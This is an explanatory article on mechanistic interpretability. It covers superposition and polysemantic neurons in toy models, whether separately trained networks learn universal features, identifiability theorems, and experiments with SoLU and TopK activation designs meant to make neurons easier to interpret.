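# Neural network architecture and interpretability: whether some designs are easier to understand, and whether separately trained models learn the same features

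## What it means for a network to be easy to understand, and for features to be universal

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the network's design, called its architecture, and a training procedure that automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The trained network may translate Dutch or write working code, but nobody can tell how it does so just by looking at the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by searching the network for the representations and steps that produce its behaviour.

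How far that labour goes depends on two questions. The first is whether a different architecture would give a network that people find easier to understand, and how much performance it would lose. Such a design would reduce the work of studying each model. The second is whether separately trained networks end up with the same internal parts, a claim researchers call *universality*. If the claim is true, a finding about one network also holds for the rest.

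### Inside a language model

A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and each layer adds its output to whatever is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is

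h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output),

where h(0) is the token's starting vector. At the end, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask what any one component contributed.

The two terms in the bracket come from two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. Which tokens it reads from, and what it copies from them, are separable matters. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) process each position by itself, and they are made of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The simplest common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero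 and leaves positive ones alone; GELU is a smoother relative. The whole layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

with σ for the activation function, W_in and W_out for the weights and the two b's for the constants. A neuron's row in W_in settles which inputs make it fire, and its column in W_out settles what it adds to the stream when it does.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. This is one reason the stream's contents are hard to interpret.

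### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is commonly understood as a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge curving to the left or text being in German. A stricter definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any chemical regularity that a protein-folding network might learn before chemists do. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network will reliably give its own neuron, and they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. It also presumes an answer to whether separately trained models learn the same features, because it assumes that large networks would mostly give neurons to the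 same properties.

Researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this view as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some representations are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces.

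Whether one of those directions is likely to coincide with a single neuron depends on where it is in the network. In the residual stream, one could rotate the axes, and the surrounding weights to match, without changing the model's behavior, so no single coordinate has a particular meaning. In an MLP layer, a rotation would change the result because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

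Neurons often respond to several unrelated properties. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and a neuron that responds to a single property is called *monosemantic*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to make it fire as strongly as possible showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

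The favoured explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions, but the features then interfere with each other. Whether it benefits overall depends mostly on how rarely the features occur. Olah and colleagues seem to have observed superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that these can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

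Three more tools recur throughout this research.

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary; the training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and heavy use of the dictionary. Many of the resulting directions are easier to interpret than neurons are.
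- A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable task. In InceptionV1, for instance, simple detectors of lines and small curves feed a larger curve detector, exciting it where their orientation matches and inhibiting it where theirs is opposite.
- *Ablation* means switching a component off, or fixing it at zero or at its average, to see what depends on it. If a proposed circuit is right, removing it should ruin the task, and removing the rest should do little harm.

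### Four yardsticks for "easy to understand"

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) clearly state the idea of designing a network to be easy to understand, instead of taking apart whatever training produces. Interpretability researchers, unlike most reverse engineers, can also design the system they study. Many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easily people can reverse engineer them. Any comparison must also account for performance because, as Elhage and colleagues note, anyone can have an interpretable model by replacing the network with a linear regression, which will then perform terribly.

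Ease of understanding is harder to measure than performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. That standard is demanding, so studies of architecture mostly use one of four proxies instead.

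One way to measure how easy a network is to understand is to have people rate a unit's strongest examples. In the study of softmax linear units, raters saw about 20 text snippets on which a neuron fired heavily. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters were some of the study's own authors, and their standards differed. One passed about 20% of the ordinary model's neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. A more serious problem is that strong firings don't show what a neuron does when it fires weakly. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that the measure is probably a poor guide for building monosemantic models.

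**Automated explanation scores** use a language model in place of a human rater. The model reads text on which a unit fires, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict the unit's activity on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This method can grade far more units than people could. But *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) observes that such explanations are based only on what activates the unit. A high score is no evidence that the unit affects the network's behaviour in the way the explanation suggests.

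**Circuit size.** Researchers pick a task and look for the smallest set of components that still performs it. A smaller circuit leaves less to explain. Of the four measures, this one comes closest to describing the network's mechanism, but the count depends on which prompts define the task, how much of the original performance the circuit must recover, and whether researchers count attention heads, neurons or individual weights. Sizes from different studies are therefore hard to compare. A small circuit could also still be very hard to understand if its neurons are polysemantic.

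**How well a single neuron detects a concept.** Researchers label examples for a concept, such as French text, and check how well one neuron's activation separates the examples that have it from those that don't. They can compare this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a whole layer's activations. If a probe succeeds and every single neuron fails, the information is present but spread across neurons. Unlike the first measure, this one counts both false positives and false negatives. But it only covers concepts that somebody thought to label, and a correlation doesn't show whether the network uses what the neuron detects.

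A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so calling it "more interpretable" means little without saying by which measure.

### From convergent learning to universality

The question of whether separately trained networks learn the same features is older than most of this vocabulary. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier four times, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks scored almost identically, between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks had learned the same features or different features that happened to work equally well.

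The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network has no relation to neuron 12 in another. In 2015, Li and colleagues therefore matched neurons by correlating each neuron's activity with that of every neuron in the same layer of a second network. The best pairs in the first layer correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at around 0.3, so some features had almost perfect counterparts and others appeared in only one network. Forcing a strict one-to-one pairing often made the matches much worse. They suggested that one network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which leaves the sixth without a partner. They also found small groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in both networks although the individual neurons differed. Whether the networks had learned the same features therefore depended on whether one compared individual neurons or the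 subspaces that groups of neurons span.

Five years later Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, stated the idea in the form the field still debates. They made three claims, all of which they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The third is the universality claim. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Schwann's last claim was badly wrong, but they thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

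They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They were also wary of relying on correlations, as Li and colleagues had, because different features can be strongly correlated, as fur detectors and dog-body detectors are because dogs have fur. To show universality properly, one would have to characterise a feature in several models and then find that the same weights produce it in each.

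Anyone making a claim of this kind also has to specify what is supposed to match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, separate four levels:

- *Functional* agreement concerns inputs and outputs: two models make the same next-token predictions.
- *Algorithmic* agreement concerns the steps in between, for example whether every transformer trained to sort strings learns the same sorting algorithm.
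- *Representational* agreement concerns the information in the activations, such as whether every model keeps track of each token's position in the text.
- *Implementation* agreement concerns individual parts: whether both models contain, say, a neuron that fires on French.

Two networks can agree on one level but not on the next. They can sort the same strings by different methods, or use the same method but implement it in different neurons. Agreement at any level can also be partial. Neurons often don't match at the last level, and in the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, only 1 to 5% of them recur from one training run to another. How the models differ also matters. Changing only the *seed*, the random number that fixes the starting weights, is about the smallest change possible, while changing the size, architecture or training set is a larger one.

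*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) makes a coarser distinction that applies across these levels. Universality is *strong* if the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. It is *weak* if models share common principles but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, defines weak universality in nearly the same way, allowing the details to vary with seed, architecture and training settings.

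How researchers should plan their work depends partly on which form is true. Olah and colleagues imagine that, if the strong form is true, researchers could fill in a "periodic table of visual features" once and consult it for every new model. Painstaking work on small networks would then also help explain large ones. If universality is mostly false, they see little choice but to focus on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that detailed manual analysis would then make less sense than automated methods that can be rerun on each model. Under the weak form, researchers could reuse the principles but would have to find the parts again in each model.

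Some researchers already have to assume some form of universality. Ronge and colleagues wanted to test what Anthropic had reported about features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can't inspect that model's internals. They used Meta's open Llama 3.1 instead and explicitly assumed "weak" universality, meaning that different models arrive at similar features. This is a stronger assumption than the weak universality of Chughtai and colleagues. If only the principles carry over between models, a fragile feature in Llama is limited evidence about Claude.

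## What theory predicts about architecture and shared features

To find out when superposition is useful, theorists study networks small enough to solve by hand. In the standard example, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. They wanted to see what training would do with the features that didn't fit.

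### Two features in one dimension

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A matrix W compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of W expands these back to n. The network then adds a bias b and applies a ReLU, so its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. Each synthetic feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. This imitates the rarity of many real features. For example, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image don't contain a dog's head.

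Take two equally important features and a single hidden dimension, and suppose that each feature is independently active with probability p. The network could give the dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and always guess the second feature's mean, p/2. Its error is then the variance of the second feature. The feature's square averages p/3, and subtracting the square of its mean leaves

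cost of storing one feature = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network could store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is now x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. When both are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so

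cost of storing both features = p²/3.

Sharing a dimension produces less error than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1 its error is about a ninth as large, and at p = 0.01 about a hundredth. This is because a network that drops a feature makes an error every time that feature occurs, but if two features share a dimension, it makes an error only when they occur together. A network is therefore more likely to develop units with more than one meaning when features are rare.

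This depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear version never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions; it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. Linear probes that read the hidden number from outside have the same problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar example with features that are either on or off. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer. So a poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

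I wouldn't put much weight on the number 4/7 itself.

The crossover depends on the model's details. For on/off features, Shi and colleagues put it at p = 1/2, assuming that the network outputs zero for the feature it drops; if it outputs the mean instead, the crossover falls to 1/3. Tom McGrath calculated that, in a version without a bias, two common and important features can also end up pointing the same way, so that the network confuses them. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a related model with a quadratic loss, in which sharing can help only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much it is dominated by rare large values, exceeds 3, the figure for a normal distribution. A feature that is uniform between −1 and 1 when active has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so sharing can help only when p is below 3/5. In all of these versions,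 sharing is the better option once features are rare enough.

Larger versions behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They suspect that some of this regular geometry is specific to the toy model.

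A bigger difference between the toy and a real MLP layer is that the toy only stores features, while an MLP layer computes new ones. There is weaker evidence that training favours sharing in that case, and Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about it. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, apparently because its neurons shared the work. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage vanished without the mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean task with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others, so rarity alone didn't produce sharing in this task. The neurons shared the work only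 when the error was raised to a higher power, which penalises large errors more. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron handled ten to twelve features.

### Which axes can carry meaning

There is reason to expect features to line up with neurons only in layers with a privileged basis, which can be identified with a line of algebra.

Suppose a vector h passes from one linear map to another, so that the next step computes Uh. If we replace h with Mh and U with UM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, the next step computes UM⁻¹Mh = Uh. The output is unchanged, but every coordinate of the vector is now a different mixture of the old ones. The network's behaviour is therefore no basis for preferring one set of axes.

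An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotated network computes something different. One can still reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive factors, adjusting the surrounding weights to match, but one can't mix them.

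In a transformer, the rotation argument applies to the token embeddings as well as the residual stream. In the basic design, it also applies to the queries and keys inside an attention head, because they affect the output only through their dot products, which don't change when both are rotated together. The argument doesn't apply to MLP neurons, which is why attempts to make neurons easier to interpret, such as the softmax linear unit (SoLU), often start with the activation function.

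The argument also separates superposition from rotation as causes of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles, one per neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both features, although the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. They therefore define superposition as feature directions that overlap while the features remain recoverable, regardless of how many features each neuron responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* likewise shows neurons that look polysemantic even though there are as many neurons as features, so counting polysemantic neurons can't show how much superposition a network has.

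### Why more neurons may not be a cure

A wider layer would solve the problem if the only cause were a lack of room. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* on a network that had to recover 512 features, with an average of eight active at a time, from a random projection onto 64 numbers. The hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features. They showed the trained network each feature alone and called a neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from one feature.

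Networks with the same architecture but different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably help to silence weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1, and the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, though about 64 very polysemantic neurons remained. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation, and simple attempts to save computation with sparsity made the loss much worse. On a harder task, which required computing absolute values, negative biases alone weren't enough. The training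 results are encouraging, but they come from a task where the experimenters knew all the features in advance.

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed one way polysemantic neurons can arise by chance. Their network resembles the toy model above, but has at least as many hidden neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on the absolute size of the activations. The penalty makes the hidden axes meaningful even though the hidden layer has no activation function.

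At the start of training, the weights are random, so each feature has some neuron that happens to respond to it most strongly. The penalty shrinks all of that feature's weights by the same amount, while the benefit of representing the feature increases large weights more than small ones. Usually, the strongest neuron keeps its weight and the others fall to zero. With m neurons, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share a strongest neuron is roughly n²/(2m).

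In about half of these, the two features have weights of the same sign and interfere until the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and the neuron keeps both features, as in the two-feature example. That leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. This formula fitted experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons well. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest network and four for the widest, which had sixteen times as many neurons as features. A network would need on the order of n² neurons to avoid polysemantic neurons through width alone.

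Such collisions persist easily in this set-up because each training input contains only one feature, so two features that share a neuron never interfere with each other. Lecomte and colleagues think this is fairly realistic because unrelated features seldom occur together, but they didn't measure what happens when they do. They also acknowledge that their penalty is uncommon in practice, although a later version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. It remains unknown how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from chance. If much of it does, a change in training could remove it without a new architecture. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

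### When two models must share a representation

The rotation argument also limits what we can expect separately trained networks to have in common. If a network's behaviour doesn't determine its axes, two networks that behave identically can still differ by a change of axes. Identifiability theory studies which parts of a model are determined by its outputs, and its results are surprisingly strong for the last layer before the output.

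Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models in which the probability of label y, given input x, is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the final vector for the text so far and g(y) is the output vector of a possible next token. GPT-2, BERT and many image classifiers fit this description. Suppose that two such models, both with M-dimensional vectors, give the same probabilities for every input. For any two tokens a and b, divide the probability of one by that of the other. The normalising constants cancel, and taking logarithms gives

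(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x),

where the primes mark the second model. Now do this for M pairs of tokens and collect the differences as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = Af′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The same matrix A works for every input. The two representations are therefore equal up to an invertible linear map.

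The main condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, is that M pairs of tokens have differences that are linearly independent in both models. This requires at least M + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens for 768 dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer has too few. The proof puts no condition on how the network computes f, so two models with entirely different architectures must agree in this sense if their outputs and final dimensions are the same. Functional agreement, in Gurnee and colleagues' terms, then implies representational agreement, at least in one layer.

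The theorem does not imply that neurons match, because A can be any invertible matrix and may mix every coordinate with every other. If a linear probe can read a property from one model's final vector, another linear probe can read it from the other's. If the first model's vector is a sum of feature directions, the second's is a sum of the same features along different directions. But A may also stretch and tilt the space, so features at right angles in one model may overlap heavily in the other. The two models may also have produced their final vectors with different circuits. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that models converge on a shared representation as they improve, goes well beyond this theorem.

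The theorem also does not provide a way to find the feature directions. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. In one analysis they cite, sparse autoencoders recover the true features only under strict conditions on how rarely the features occur.

### When outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal probabilities are enough to make two models' representations similar. They proved that a small KL divergence between the models' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are similar. KL divergence measures the difference between probability distributions and is closely related to the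 loss that language models are trained on.

The proof constructs a pair of models. In the first, inputs with the same label form a cluster near the output vector for that label. The second rearranges the clusters and moves the output vectors with them, so every input is still closest to the vector for the right label but has different neighbours. Lengthening all the output vectors then makes both models almost certain of the same labels. The models still differ on which wrong label is the next most likely, but the wrong labels now have so little probability that this difference adds little to the KL divergence between the models' predictions. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean correlation between the representations, after the best linear alignment, stayed at or below 0.001.

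The construction needs more labels than dimensions, as the identifiability theorem does, and it needs models that can become arbitrarily confident. Language models often come close to this, since only a few next tokens may be plausible. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a last layer of only two dimensions. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, yet the correlation was only 0.55. This trained example is weaker than the construction because the KL divergence between the two models was above 1.1, so they performed equally well without giving nearly equal outputs. In further experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

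A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that two models' representations must be close to linearly related if the mean squared difference between their logits is small enough. The logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) from which the probabilities are computed. Unlike the KL divergence, the squared logit distance gives errors on unlikely labels as much weight as errors on likely ones. A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee if neither model assigns any label a probability below some floor τ, but the bound on the squared logit distance is then the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. The floor can be at most one divided by the number of labels, so for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the factor is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

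The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues tested this on bird images labelled with 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes recovered the attributes from them barely better than chance (about 3%). For students trained on one version of the logit distance, probe accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. These students also matched the teacher's probabilities more closely, so some of the gain may come from better imitation overall. Still, a researcher who has found a concept in the teacher can't assume that an accurate student represents it the same way.

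All these theorems concern the last layer, but most of the neurons and attention heads that interpretability researchers study are in earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. The limited evidence suggests that models agree less in those layers. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more closely related by linear maps than the three earlier layers they tested.

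## Experiments that replace the activation function

Toy models suggest that the activation function affects how many meanings a neuron has. Only experiments on trained models can show how large the effect is and how much changing the function reduces performance. The best-known attempt dates from June 2022, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU).

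### SoLU

Their ordinary models used GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). With this function, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which takes the exponential of every entry in the layer and divides each one by their sum:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Because of the shared sum, each neuron's activation suppresses the others. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a neuron that fires alone keeps 95% of its activation. It turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so four neurons that fire equally lose three quarters of theirs. They lose the same fraction when they fire more strongly, so (2, 2, 2, 2), which is as long a vector as (4, 0, 0, 0), also shrinks to a quarter of its length. A feature that lines up with one neuron therefore gets through the layer almost intact, while one that is spread over many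 neurons comes out weak. Training should then tend to line features up with neurons.

In preliminary experiments, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret. But the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. One would expect this loss if networks benefit from storing more features than they have neurons.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but there was no general trend.

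The repair also undid part of the design. Multiplying every entry by the same number doesn't change the result of LayerNorm, and dividing by the softmax's sum is just such a multiplication. So

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)),

and the competition between neurons no longer affects what the model computes. The exponential still exaggerates differences: inputs of 4 and 1 come out in a ratio of about 80 to 1. But a weak pattern that is spread over several neurons can now recover. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1). A pattern four times as strong, (4, 4, 0, 0), gives the same final result. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where the weak pattern looks faint, but the rest of the model receives it at full strength.

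### What the raters found, and what they could have missed

At each of five model sizes, the blinded raters judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model. In the four sizes with 1 to 40 layers, they found a plausible single meaning for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. The gap was similar at all four sizes, so it probably isn't due to chance.

In the largest pair of models, which had 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. The neurons of larger models may represent subtler concepts that a rater can't recognise in a minute or two, or SoLU may work less well at that scale.

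Another 60 neurons, for a total of 660, came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from the LayerNorm, but 60 neurons at one model size are too few to measure how much.

SoLU was especially helpful in the early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, none of which fired on the English word. Many early neurons seemed to assemble tokens into words, and many late ones seemed to turn words back into tokens. For example, one late neuron fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers". In the middle layers, one neuron fired on numbers only when they were counts of people.

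A few of these interpretations have better support than a quick look at examples. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the output only by raising or lowering the scores of next tokens, so researchers can calculate its effect from the weights. One neuron fired on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of tokens typical of base64 and lowered those of common English words, as expected if the neuron detects base64.

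The most serious objection to SoLU, raised by Elhage and colleagues themselves, is that it may hide some features while it exposes others. One of them studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this interpretation. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, so the result could be biased. But it is what one would expect if features that don't line up with neurons pass through the SoLU as small activations and LayerNorm then enlarges them. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly believe they had found all the features.

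The return of performance also suggests that a SoLU model that matches an ordinary one has probably kept much of its superposition somewhere. Elhage and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence that superposition exists in language models.

The ratings could not have revealed these hidden features, because they covered only strong firings. Elhage and colleagues later expressed doubts about this measure, which apply particularly to models designed to have clean strong activations, as SoLU models are. The raters also rarely saw text that contained the supposed pattern but did not activate the neuron, so a neuron that responded to only some phrases about music could pass as a music neuron. The rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence that SoLU changes what neurons do when they fire strongly, but weak evidence that it makes them monosemantic.

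The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. It also reports that a later method, which draws graphs of the text that activates their neurons, fails for the more complex neurons in later layers.

### Keeping only the largest activations

SoLU shrinks weak activations but leaves them in place, where a later step can enlarge them again. A stricter design deletes them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models whose MLP layers compute

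MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where V_in and V_out are the weights and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to exactly zero. For each token, the layer's output is a sum of at most K vectors, one for each neuron that still fires.

A layer where only a few neurons can fire at once needs many neurons, and each can specialise. The main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and K is 8, so about one neuron in a thousand fires on any token. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that rarely fired.

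They measured interpretability with an automated explanation score on 100 random neurons from each model. In this version, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron and then used its description to predict whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new examples. The score is the share of correct predictions. The neuron fired on half of the examples, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
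|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer, main model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone made little difference, and the confidence intervals of the second and third models overlap. The large gain came with the limit on active neurons. All the models started from the same seed and saw the data in the same order, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

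Korznikov and colleagues also varied the width and the limit across 35 models. If M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the width of the residual stream, then the loss on new text was roughly

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. Korznikov and colleagues consider this a moderate tradeoff and suggest that larger interpretable models may not have to sacrifice performance. The tradeoff looks worse in comparison with a model that has no limit, since the ordinary model in the second row reached the same loss with an eighth of the neurons. Very wide layers also leave more neurons unused. Doubling the main model's width raised the share of neurons that practically never fired from 3.5% to 22.9%.

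### Whether TopK solves SoLU's problem

TopK removes one way that features can be hidden, because it sets every activation outside the top eight to zero and rescaling can't recover them. Korznikov and colleagues contrast this with SoLU, noting that reduced activations can mask polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them.

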